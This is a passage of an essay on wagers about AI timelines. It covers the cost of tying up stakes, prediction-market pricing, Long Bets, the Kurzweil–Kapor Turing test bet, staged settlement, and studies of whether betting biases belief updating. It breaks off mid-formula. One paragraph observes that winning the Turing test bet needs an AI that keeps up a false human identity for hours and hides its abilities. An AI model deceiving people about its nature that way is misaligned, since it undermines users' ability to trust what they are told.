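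Interest rates are no longer low, as they were when the argument began. In March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that by August, real yields on 30-year US bonds were around 3%, close to an 18-year high. Analysts in the article mostly blamed heavy borrowing by technology companies and governments. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* cites an estimate by the bank ING that AI accounts for a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, and that about 70% of that fifth comes from hopes of faster growth, which would be only about 14% of the total rise.

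Even that may be too much. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, notes that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and he attributes the rise in yields to government deficits. But one week is a short test, and investors were worried about regulation and permits for data centres, which might delay AI without changing how much investors expect from it eventually.

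The higher rates matter more directly for Caplan. At a real return of 3%, $100 would grow to about $147 in 13 years, well short of the $200 that Yudkowsky will owe him if people are around in 2030.

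## Making a bet that lasts for years

Caplan can easily do without $100 for 13 years. When the stakes are larger, the wait alone can stop two people from betting, even if they disagree strongly and trust each other to pay.

### The return on locked money

Suppose a long-timeline bettor bets $3 against an opponent's $1 that AI won't reach some milestone within eight years, and a third party holds the $4 in cash until then. If the bettor wins, the $3 becomes $4, a return of 33% over eight years, or about 3.7% a year. Even this best outcome is worse than the return on a safe bond that pays 4% a year.

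Let *q* be the chance of winning, *L* the stake, *W* the winnings, *r* the yearly return available elsewhere and *t* the number of years. The bet beats the other investment if

*q*(*L* + *W*) > *L*(1 + *r*)^*t*.

The table applies this to both sides of the bet, assuming that the third party pays out only at the end.

| Return elsewhere | Long-timeline bettor needs a credence below | Short-timeline bettor needs a credence above |
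|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 2% | 12% | 29% |
| 3.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 7% | no credence is low enough | 43% |

Two people with credences of 5% and 30% would both expect to gain from this bet if waiting cost nothing. If they can earn 3.5% on their money elsewhere, both should refuse the bet, even though they disagree just as much.

Whoever puts up more money loses more interest while waiting for the bet to settle. In a bet of $3 against $1, at 3.5% interest, one bettor gives up 10.5 cents in a year for a chance to win $1, while the other gives up 3.5 cents for a chance to win $3. In bets on AI, the sceptic often has the larger stake. The sceptic also can't win before the deadline, whereas many bets pay the short-timeline bettor as soon as the milestone is reached.

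The cost of tying up the stakes disappears if both sides keep their money until the end, as the bettors on US growth do. It also shrinks if the two sides set the stakes in index-fund units and the third party buys the fund.

### Why long-dated prices move towards 50%

Traders on a prediction market pay when they buy, so their money is tied up until they sell or the market settles. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, and people read a price of 80 cents as an 80% chance. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) models how waiting affects these prices. The traders in the model care only about expected profit but value a dollar at settlement less than a dollar today.

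If the price is 80 cents and traders value $1.10 at settlement the same as $1 now, a buyer needs a credence above 0.80 × 1.1, or 88%. A seller, who bets against the event, pays 20 cents and needs the chance of a "no" to be above 0.20 × 1.1, or 22%, which means a credence below 78%. Everyone between 78% and 88% stays out. That range extends eight points above the price but only two below it, so the market usually loses more buyers than sellers, and the price falls. At 20 cents the range is 12% to 22%, so the market usually loses more sellers than buyers, and the price rises.

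Page and Clemen tested the model on 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money site. Most of the markets were about sport or politics, and they generally lasted more than a month. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

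Page and Clemen found that traders could have exploited this pattern by buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below, which would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of their data. But that profit disappears for a trader who discounts the future by 25% a year. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, possibly because skilled traders expected to earn far more than bank interest by using the same money for several short-term bets.

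The model does not explain everything in the data. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody who only wants a profit should pay more than 95 cents for a contract with a year left, but some traders did. Page and Clemen suspect these people enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price others saw. Prices might also become more accurate near the end of a contract simply because people know more by then.

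A price of 20% on a distant AI milestone may therefore be too high. But traders with short timelines who expect their winnings to lose value will pay less for the contract, which lowers the price. A reader who doesn't know the size of either effect can't correct for them.

### Interest on open positions

The two largest prediction-market sites now pay customers interest while their bets are open. In October 2024, Kalshi introduced 4.05% interest on both cash and open positions, so customers no longer had to give up interest to make a trade. It now pays 3.5% to eligible US customers whose balance averages at least $250. Polymarket pays 4% on selected markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate". The markets it lists as eligible are about elections, national leaders and the war in Ukraine, and none is about AI.

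Both sites calculate interest on a position's current value. If someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, they earn interest on $250, not on the $500 they paid.

Few long-dated markets have settled since these payments began, so Maresca simulated some in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). In each simulation, ten GPT-5.2 agents with $10,000 each traded for ten rounds on an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Each agent saw 200 random draws as evidence of this probability. Money they kept out of the market could earn 4% a year safely, or an expected 10% with some risk. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away and whether positions earned interest, and ran each combination 100 times.

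| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Maresca suggests earlier work may have overstated the bias, since a theoretical model predicted about 6 points for the same two-year wait.

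The comparison with Intrade is less convincing. Page and Clemen found gaps of 4.7 and 7.4 points at prices of 20% and 80%, but prices near 0 and 100%, where Maresca tested, were nearly accurate. The agents also had equally good information at both horizons, whereas human traders usually know less about distant events. The simulation gives better evidence on participation, because the fall from 75% to 17% is large and has an obvious cause, though people may not divide their savings as GPT-5.2 does.

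Interest helps some bettors more than others. Suppose the sceptic with $3 buys four "no" contracts at 75 cents each, which will pay $4 in eight years if the milestone doesn't arrive. If the price stays at 75 cents until then, interest at 3.5% adds about 95 cents. A bettor who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account at the same rate can now accept if they think the milestone has less than a 25% chance of arriving, just as if there were no wait. But a bettor who would otherwise own shares returning 7% should still decline, because $3 in shares would become $5.15, while even a certain win would bring in $4.95.

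### Default, death and lost contact

People who bet privately can promise to pay instead of locking up money, but then each has to rely on the other. Kaufman (2019), in *Long Term Bets*, describes three arrangements he has used. For most of his bets, the two sides confirm the terms by email and trust each other. With more money or less trust, both can pay into a joint investment account. With very little trust, they can use the charitable betting site Long Bets. Kaufman also suggests that a friend trusted by both sides could invest the stakes and send everything to the winner's charity, and he offered to be that friend.

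Each arrangement has a cost. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning an even bet of $1,000 that ends in ten years. Suppose also that each year there is a 3% chance that A's opponent dies without providing for the debt, loses touch, runs out of money or decides not to pay. The chance that the opponent will pay after ten years is then 0.97^10, or about 74%. The table compares A's expected gain with what A would have without the bet, assuming investments return 4% a year.

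| Arrangement | A's expected gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| Promise from an opponent who is certain to pay | $400 |
| Promise with a 3% yearly risk of default | $216 |
| Third party holds both stakes in cash | −$80 |
| Third party invests both stakes at 4% | $592 |

Holding the stakes in cash is worse for A than a one-in-four chance of not being paid, because the $1,000 would otherwise have grown to $1,480. The last arrangement gives the largest gain partly because the stakes grow, so the $592 is worth only $400 in today's money. It also requires a third party who charges nothing and won't lose or steal the money. A joint account gives less protection, since the opponent may still cheat or disappear.

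The risk of default usually matters more to the long-timeline bettor, who can't win until the deadline. Bets also differ on what happens if a bettor dies. Colbourn's heirs will owe Grilo the money if Colbourn dies, while Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that a death would cancel the payment.

### Long Bets

Kevin Kelly writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that he and Stewart Brand founded Long Bets in 2002 to make forecasters more accountable and encourage long-term thinking. Bettors must publish their reasoning. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* sets a minimum stake of $200 a side, and stakes count as tax-deductible donations. Paying at the start removes the risk that the loser won't pay, but it adds the cost of waiting, and the foundation keeps half of the growth, which works as a fee. Kaufman calculated that over 30 years, with a 4% return after inflation, the foundation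 would receive 41% of the final sum.

The fund's return affects how sure a bettor has to be for this to raise more money for charity than investing the stake and donating it later. Gwern assumed the fund would return 3% after the foundation took its share, compared with 7% from stocks. Kaufman (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, assumed the fund would earn the full 7% before the foundation took its share.

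| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed, with Gwern's assumptions | With Kaufman's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 5 years | 60% | 58% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 15 years | 89% | 73% |
| 20 years | impossible | 79% |
| 27 years | impossible | 86% |

Both find that the site makes its longest bets the least attractive. They disagree about whether a very long bet can ever be worthwhile, which depends almost entirely on how the foundation invests the money.

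Warren Buffett avoided the problem in the best-known bet on Long Bets, that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. According to Gwern, he and his opponent each spent $318,250 on government bonds that would be worth $500,000 at the end, instead of giving the site their stakes to invest. In 2012, after the bonds had risen to almost their full value, the bettors replaced them with shares in Buffett's company. So two people can guarantee payment without leaving the money idle, although buying and replacing collateral is a lot of trouble for a $200 bet.

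Few people have used the site, which by February 2017 had registered 29 bets in 15 years. Gwern offered to bet against several predictions he considered hopeless, but found few or no takers. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Kelly offered to host on the site a $500,000 bet on AGI that they and others had proposed to Elon Musk, who had not replied.

### Kurzweil and Kapor

The first bet on the site, the Long Now Foundation's *Bet 1* (2002), was about AI. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. In this test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

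Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules that do. Three judges each spend two hours chatting with the computer and two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
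- Each judge ranks all four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second test, the ranking test, is harder than it looks. A computer that no judge could tell from a person would do no better than the people on average, so it would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. Ignoring ties, a perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials about 88% of the time, but all three only about 13% of the time. The result could depend on how many passes a committee decides to require.

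Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on the three-member committee or send a representative, and those two members choose the third. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent the views in his published essay. This lets the bet continue even if both men die, but a representative guided only by an essay might accept a compromise that the original bettor would have refused.

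The bet is still open. In 2014, people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) noted that this was not the test in the bet. Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected many more dubious claims. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to forecasters on Metaculus. By late 2025, 525 people had answered, and their combined forecast gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

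Kapor might still win on a technicality. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The rules allow the computer to invent a life story, and whoever calls a session can choose the computer. Kurzweil therefore needs only one capable system that will keep up a false identity for hours and hide any abilities no human has. The committee must hold a final session in 2029, but either man could concede before then.

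### Settling a bet in stages

Tamay Besiroglu, who had offered the milestone bets with Barnett, also proposed a way to bet on a distant question without waiting for the answer. Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, had in mind two people who disagree about the long term but can't find a related question that the next five years will settle. They would proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the event, the odds and the stakes, and promise to report their credences after five years.
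2. When the time comes, each sends a credence to an intermediary, who announces both at once.
3. Either of them can then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two reports is from the odds they originally agreed.
4. Each must accept follow-up bets from the other at the credence they reported. The other person chooses the side, and they agree on a range of sizes in advance.
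5. If neither ends the original bet, they report again every five years until they settle or the answer is known.

Suppose A thinks transformative AI by 2050 is 60% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely. They agree on an implied probability of 40%, so A stakes $400 and B stakes $600. Five years later, A reports 70% and B reports 40%. Their average is now 55%, 15 percentage points above the agreed 40%. Besiroglu did not give an exact formula, but a simple one would multiply this difference by the total stakes, so B would pay A 0.15 × $1,000 = $150. If the average had fallen to 25%, A would have paid B $150.

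This frees both people from a 2050 deadline. It also pays A before transformative AI arrives, while money is still useful.

A can increase the payment by exaggerating. If A believes 70% but reports 90%, the average rises from 55% to 65% and B owes $250 instead of $150. The follow-up bets should discourage this, because B can now demand a bet at 90%, in which A risks $450 to win $50. On A's real belief, that bet has an expected value of 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $450 = −$100, which exactly cancels the extra $100. Each percentage point of exaggeration gains A 0.5% of the original stakes and loses A 1% of the follow-up stakes, so the follow-up bet must be more than half the size of the original to deter exaggeration. Besiroglu said only that it should be a non-trivial fraction.

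A large follow-up bet creates the opposite temptation. Suppose the follow-up stakes total $1,000 and A, who believes 70%, reports 60%. This reduces the payment by $50. But B, who believes 40%, will bet against the event at 60%, so A risks $600 to win $400 and expects to gain 0.7 × $400 − 0.3 × $600 = $100. Understating therefore leaves A $50 better off. If B had come to believe 80% and bet on the event instead, A would expect to lose money by understating, so the penalty deters misreporting only to the extent that A is unsure which side B will take. One of Besiroglu's readers also pointed out that someone with other bets on the same outcome could use them to avoid the penalty.

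When Kokotajlo asked whether bettors would have to accept follow-up bets from anyone, Besiroglu replied that he meant only from the original opponent. Accepting bets from everyone would be a much bigger commitment, though it would make a bettor less sure which side people would take.

One bettor can owe the other money even if neither has changed their mind. Suppose B had accepted worse terms at the start, with an implied probability of 30%. Five years later, A still reports 60% and B still reports 20%. The average is 40%, ten points above the agreed 30%, so B owes A $100. An onlooker might think that both had moved towards shorter timelines, but B owes the money because A negotiated better terms at the start.

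Besiroglu answered that better terms raise a bettor's expected return in any bet. He advised onlookers to pay more attention to large bets, which tend to be less lopsided, and to bets between people whose judgement they trust. The reader who had raised the problem replied that nobody can tell how lopsided a bet is if the parties hide their credences. If A and B published theirs at the start, onlookers could see that the average had been 40% all along.

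Another reader doubted that the reports would get closer to the truth when nobody can test the question before it is settled. The forecasts in the tournament between superforecasters and AI experts did not converge, which supports this doubt. The reader preferred to look for short-term questions on which the two sides' reasoning leads to different predictions. If the two sides can't find any, they could bet on where a Metaculus forecast or a busy prediction market will stand in a few years. Such a bet ends on a fixed date and does not depend on either side's honesty, but it tests who can predict a crowd's opinion of AI.

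## Whether holding a bet makes people slower to update

Besiroglu's staged bet depends on two people reporting honest credences after five years of betting against each other, but by then the bet may have changed what they believe. A short-timeline bettor who has staked money and a reputation on fast progress has a motive to explain away a year of slow progress, and the long-timeline bettor has the same motive after a year of rapid progress. The longer the bet runs, the more news they both interpret while committed to a side.

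Even a mild bias could add up over time. Suppose A gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in time and bets that it will, while B gives it 20% and bets that it won't. Every year brings one piece of news that is twice as likely if the milestone will arrive in time, and another that is twice as likely if it won't. An impartial person would end the year with the same credence, because the two cancel out. But suppose each bettor accepts welcome news in full and gives unwelcome news half its proper weight, so that news which should halve their odds of winning divides them only by √2, or about 1.4. After one year A is at 68% and B at 15%. After five years A is at 89% and B at 4%, so their disagreement has grown from 40 percentage points to 85 even though they saw the same evidence.

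A bet could also bias people without making them slower to update. If signing it moved A from 60% to 70% overnight, A would be overconfident but could still give all later news its proper weight. To tell this one-time shift from slower updating, researchers have to measure belief repeatedly as news arrives, and many experiments on betting measure it only once.

### Wanting to win, justifying a choice and looking consistent

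People may believe something because it would pay them. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, models this by multiplying the probability of each outcome by *e*^(ψ × payoff), where ψ measures how optimistic the person is. If a bet pays *W* for a win and costs *L* for a loss, the bettor's odds of winning are too high by a factor of

*e*^(ψ*W*) / *e*^(−ψ*L*) = *e*^(ψ(*W* + *L*)).

Doubling both stakes squares this factor. If one bet multiplies the odds by 1.2, a bet twice as large multiplies them by 1.44. The factor stays the same whatever news arrives, so a bettor in this model is overconfident for as long as the bet lasts but still updates at the proper rate. The error in percentage points shrinks as the answer becomes obvious, since a factor of 1.5 turns 50% into 60% but 2% into only 3%.

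A second possible reason for slower updating is that people want to believe they chose well. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that decisions cause an uncomfortable tension, called cognitive dissonance, which people relieve by thinking better of the option they chose. He also proposed that more important decisions cause more tension. On this theory, a larger stake should produce more bias, but only in someone who picked their own side. The effect of a bet's duration is less clear, because each year of waiting gives a bettor more to justify, but a decision from five years ago may also come to feel less like their own.

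Bettors may also want to look consistent in public. This affects what they say more than what they believe, and it depends more on their audience than on the size of the stake. During a long bet, they give more interviews and write more posts that they would have to contradict if they changed their minds. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two defences that forecasters use when an event fails to happen, which are that it almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The second is especially convenient for a bettor with short timelines, who can lose and say that AI will just arrive later than predicted, which will sometimes be true.

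| Motive | Effect of a larger stake | Effect of a longer bet | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to win | More bias | Bias lasts until the result is clear | It affects people who did not choose their side |
| Justifying a choice | More bias | Unclear | It affects only people who chose |
| Looking consistent | Little, unless the stake attracts attention | More past statements to defend | It disappears when nobody is watching |

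Bets on AI complicate the first row, because the bettors may not want to win. Someone who fears advanced AI and bets that it will come soon wins money only if it does, so the stake partly offsets their hope that it won't. Someone with the same fears who bets on a long timeline both hopes to be right and makes money if they are, so they are more prone to wishful thinking.

### Confidence at the betting window

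In 1968 the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster found that racetrack bettors who had just placed a bet were more confident that their horse would win than bettors who were about to place one. *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance* (Stevick, Martin and Showalter, 1991) repeated the study with 129 bettors in Charleston, West Virginia, and got the same result. *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) reported the same pattern among visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were playing games of chance, where judgement could not improve the odds.

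Only moments separated the two groups, so new information about the horses can't explain the difference. But the groups were made up of different people, so if some doubters left the queue without betting, those who bet would have looked more confident even if nobody had changed their mind. The studies also can't separate two of the motives, because anyone who places a bet has both a choice to justify and a reason to want the horse to win.

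Festinger's theory predicts a link between stakes and confidence. Stevick and colleagues compared bets above and below $5 and found no significant relationship between bet size and confidence. This is weak evidence against the link, because 129 people are too few to reveal a modest effect, and betting $10 instead of $2 on a race is not a much weightier decision.

A related group of experiments has a more serious flaw. People rate several items, choose between two of them and then rate everything again, usually giving the chosen item a higher rating than before. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* explains Chen and Risen's 2010 objection that the choice may only reveal a preference the first rating missed. Someone who rates holidays in Greece and Thailand equally and then picks Greece may have liked Greece slightly more all along. Sharot (2010) responded with an experiment on holiday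 destinations designed to separate the effect of the decision from preferences people already had. The racetrack studies largely avoid the objection, because people in the queue had presumably picked their horses already.

These results make it plausible that Brundage or Moll felt surer of winning the day after agreeing terms than the day before. They can't show how either would react to the next three years of news, because nobody interviewed the racegoers again during the race.

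### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

Mayraz tested wishful thinking on people who had not chosen their side. He showed 145 Oxford students 12 charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict each price at a later date. In half the sessions, chosen at random, the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high. In the rest they were "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000. The standard sessions paid students £1 for every £1,000 of imaginary profit on one chart chosen at random, plus up to £1 for an accurate forecast.

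Farmers predicted prices that were £452 higher on average than bakers did, though sampling error makes anything from about £210 to £690 plausible. The average leaves out 13 students who admitted to reporting something other than their best guess, and including them lowers the gap to £390. The roles were assigned at random, so the students had no decision to justify, and no audience expected them to be consistent.

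It is less clear whether larger stakes increase the bias. When Mayraz paid 50p per £1,000 of profit, the gap was £260, compared with £495 at the full rate. That fits the model, in which the bias is proportional to the stake, but the analysis included only 24 students from the low-stakes sessions, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Paying more for accuracy did not help. When Mayraz raised the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5, the gap rose from £298 to £645. The increase may also be chance, but it is clearly not the sharp fall that some theories predict. This is worrying for private bets, which pay nothing for accuracy once both sides have agreed. MacAskill will win or lose the same amount whether he now thinks fast growth is 10% or 90% likely.

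The gap was £635 on the six charts students were least sure about and £269 on the other six. Wishful thinking seems to be stronger when the evidence is hard to interpret.

*Farmers and Bakers*, a later experiment with the same two roles, had less clear results. Both groups predicted prices that were too low, except for farmers with a high tolerance for risk, who predicted prices that were too high. Low predictions were pessimistic for the typical farmer, but a baker would hope for low prices. The result therefore counts against wishful thinking among farmers but doesn't show whether the bakers were thinking wishfully.

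### Owners who overreact

Mayraz's students never had to revise a forecast as new prices appeared. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) studied people who had to, and found that having money at stake made them react more strongly to both good and bad news.

In the version of the experiment described in a 2019 draft by Hartzmark and colleagues, participants recruited online spent an allowance on three of six imaginary goods. All six started at the same price, so participants had no reason to prefer one to another, and they had to hold what they bought until the end. In each of 15 rounds, each good's price either rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising, and after every round participants estimated that chance for all six. They earned more if their goods rose in price, plus a bonus if a randomly selected estimate was close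 to the truth.

People's estimates in this set-up can be compared with a correct answer. Someone who starts out considering every possible chance of a rise equally likely, then sees *u* rises and *d* falls, should estimate the chance of a rise at (*u* + 1)/(*u* + *d* + 2). After nine rises and six falls, in any order, that is 10/17, or 59%.

People's estimates were close to this kind of benchmark for goods they did not own, but they put too much weight on recent price changes for goods they owned. When a good had gained more than 20%, owners' estimates were 5.2 percentage points higher than estimates for unowned goods with the same returns. When a good had lost value, owners' estimates were 1.9 points lower. Wishful thinking alone would have made owners too optimistic in both cases.

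People seem to overreact to news about goods they own because they pay more attention to those goods. When Hartzmark and colleagues asked people only about goods they did not own, people overreacted to news about those goods too. A long-timeline bettor with $40,000 at stake might similarly read every announcement of a new model, give the latest one too much weight, and so update too fast.

The result may not transfer so neatly to bets on AI timelines. The main analysis covered 410 of the 598 people who finished, because Hartzmark and colleagues excluded anyone whose estimates did not clearly follow the prices. That removes people who misunderstood the task, but it could also remove people who ignored evidence. With everyone included, the pattern was noisier but went in the same direction. More importantly, participants saw a price either rise or fall, with a running count. AI news comes with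 no such count, and a year of it might include mixed evidence, such as a proof of a famous theorem and a flat productivity figure.

Bettors must therefore rely on memory, which may be selective. In experiments by Godker (2021), people who had chosen to invest in a risky stock remembered, a week later, 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. An investor could therefore weigh each piece of news correctly on the day it arrived and still end up too optimistic. Kuhnen and Knutson (2011), in *The Influence of Affect on Beliefs, Preferences, and Financial Decisions*, also found that people ignored information that contradicted their earlier choices, which helped them stay in a good mood.

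Whether people update too little or too much may depend on the setting. In *Experience Effects on Wall Street vs. Main Street*, Christoffersen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared what finance professionals learned from the stock market at work and in private life. At work, their early experiences had a lasting influence and they reacted too little to later ones, while in private life their beliefs followed recent events too closely. Many people who bet on AI also work in the field, so they may be more likely to update too little.

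### Fans who won't bet against their team

In a longer test, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked American football fans to predict the winners of games every week through the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. According to Pacific Standard's *Hope Springs Eternal for NFL Fans*, fans picked their own team to win at least 60% of the time and other teams about 50% of the time. They were as biased after four months as after four weeks, although their predictions became more accurate in general, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism*.

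Unlike in the example of A and B, the bias did not grow. This is somewhat reassuring, but each week's game was a new question with its own result, so errors had less chance to accumulate. The fans were also loyal to their teams before the study began. A bettor may be less attached to one side, especially if the bet began as a friendly disagreement.

Money did not remove the fans' optimism either. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey offered people $5 or $50 for correctly predicting a single game. Even for $50, fans of one of the teams were still much more likely than neutral observers to predict that it would win.

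The fans may have believed their predictions, but *Betting Your Favorite to Win (2016)* suggests that some would rather give up money than profit from their team's defeat. In two of its studies, more than 45% of college sports fans refused a free $5 bet that paid them if their team lost. Supporters of US presidential candidates showed the same reluctance. Optimism about the result did not explain it, and larger rewards persuaded more people to accept. According to the Journalist's Resource article *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, the researchers also tested superstition and moral discomfort at profiting from other people's misery, and found no evidence for either. They concluded that people did not want to betray something central to their identity.

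Someone betting on AI timelines might be equally reluctant to reduce a loss they have come to expect. Suppose A has staked $100 at even odds on a milestone and now gives it only a 30% chance, so the bet has an expected value of −$40. On a prediction market, A can spend $60 on 100 contracts that together pay $100 if the milestone doesn't arrive. A would then gain $40 if it arrives and lose $60 if it doesn't, which reduces both the risk and the expected loss, now $30. If A refuses because hedging would feel like changing sides, an onlooker may conclude that A still expects the milestone. The lack of a hedge is therefore poor evidence that a bettor has failed to update.

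### What forecasting tournaments reward

Public bets also make people accountable, which can improve judgement. Psychologists distinguish between accountability for results and accountability for how a decision was reached. A bet is an unusually pure case of accountability for results, since the loser pays however good their reasoning was. Earlier laboratory work suggested that this kind of accountability makes people stick with decisions they have already invested in.

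In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters who were accountable for results, reasoning or both were more accurate than those who weren't accountable for either. Those who answered for results did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time.

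This is the best evidence that a bet could make someone a better forecaster, but it comes from a tournament, where forecasters could revise at any time and were scored on the forecast they held each day. Someone who realised in March that their January forecast was wrong could improve their score from then on by changing it. A bettor who realises the same thing gains nothing, because the payment depends on the side they took at the start.

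The audience's views matter too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournaments, told Beck (2017) that accountability always affects decisions but does not always improve them, and sometimes makes people conform to their audience's views. Publicity might encourage updating where readers admire people for changing their minds, but a bettor whose followers all expect AGI by 2030 faces pressure not to update.

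In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined how good forecasters revise, using data on 515 people who answered questions in four seasons of the same tournament between 2011 and 2015. They measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that the same answers weren't used for both. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for people below and above the average on one habit at a time. These scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2, twice the scale used earlier, and an average forecaster without training scores 0.36.

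| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 forecasts: 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts: 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points: 0.33 | 31 points: 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts re-entered unchanged | 1%: 0.35 | 37%: 0.37 |

People who frequently revised their forecasts were no more accurate than others at the start but were more accurate by the end. Those who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. A bettor who said 90% and now has good reason to say 40% should therefore go straight to 40% rather than move in small steps.

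The tournament gives little support to the idea that forecasters in general update too slowly. When Atanasov and colleagues simulated making everyone's revisions 20–30% larger, the final forecasts improved by only about 0.3%.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and intelligent people may simply revise more carefully. But the tournament also gave randomly selected forecasters about an hour of training, and Scientific American reports that they then made smaller and more frequent revisions. Their accuracy improved by roughly 8–10%. The training also taught them to look up how often similar events had happened before, so the improvement can't all be due to how they revised.

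### From a few weeks to five years

The typical tournament question stayed open for 81 days, and Mayraz's students spent about an hour in the laboratory. A five-year bet on AI lasts much longer and leaves far more uncertainty than a wheat chart, and greater uncertainty increased the bias in Mayraz's experiment. The bettors also wait years for a result, while the football fans stayed optimistic about their own team despite getting results every week. The greater uncertainty and the longer wait both suggest that laboratory studies may underestimate wishful thinking about AI.

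The bias Mayraz found was small, however. The £452 gap was 3.8% of the range of possible prices. As a rough comparison, 3.8% of a 20-year range of AI dates is about nine months. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree by far more than that, so wishful thinking on this scale would explain little of their disagreement.

A bet may also add little to the commitments people already have. Marcus had spent years publishing doubts about generative AI before he staked $2,000 on them, and Helm-Burger had given up a well-paid career to work on AI safety. If either is slow to change his mind, the bet is probably not the reason. Comparing public bettors with people who have never bet would exaggerate the effect of betting, because the people who bet are those who already have strong public opinions.

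How much a bet slows updating should also depend on how it is settled. Moll and MacAskill will see every quarterly growth figure, and neither can interpret 2% growth as 15%. Marcus and Brundage have more room to persuade themselves that they are right, because no statistic measures whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

Overall, the evidence supports the idea that people become modestly more confident when they bet, and this increase may last. There is much less evidence that bettors dismiss one unwelcome result after another, and the ownership experiment suggests the opposite. At least one bettor, Remmelt, halved his estimate of his chance of winning while still holding the bet. People's public statements may change more slowly than their beliefs, particularly if their reputation depends on a single prediction.

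### An experiment with real AI bets

A good test would compare people who hold a bet with people who wanted to make the same bet but, by chance, did not. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people who follow AI, ask for their credences on ten milestones with a five-year deadline, and match those who disagree. Each pair agrees on terms for one milestone.
2. A lottery cancels some of the bets. It makes others small or large, and private or public. In a separate group, a coin decides which side of a bet each person takes.
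3. Every three months, all participants privately report their credences on all ten milestones. They receive a small payment for accuracy when each question is settled. Those with public bets also publish a short statement of their current view.

People whose bets the lottery cancelled show how similar people without a stake would interpret the same news. Suppose a bad quarter for AI leads short-timeline members of this group to cut their odds on a milestone from 1:1 to 1:2. If short-timeline bettors with a live bet started at the same odds and moved only to 1:1.4, they gave the news half its proper weight. If they moved to 1:2 or beyond, they are not slow to update, even if they became more confident on the day of the lottery. Researchers would need to check good quarters separately, because someone who overreacts to all news could look the same on average as someone who ignores only bad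 news.

Comparing the groups would help to identify the motive behind a bias. If even people whose side was picked by a coin toss showed the bias, that would point to wanting to win. If only people who picked their own side showed it, that would suggest they were justifying their choice. If public bettors' statements lagged behind their private reports, the cause would more likely be a wish to look consistent.

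The experiment would have to be large. Suppose credences vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 5 points. A simple comparison needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 390

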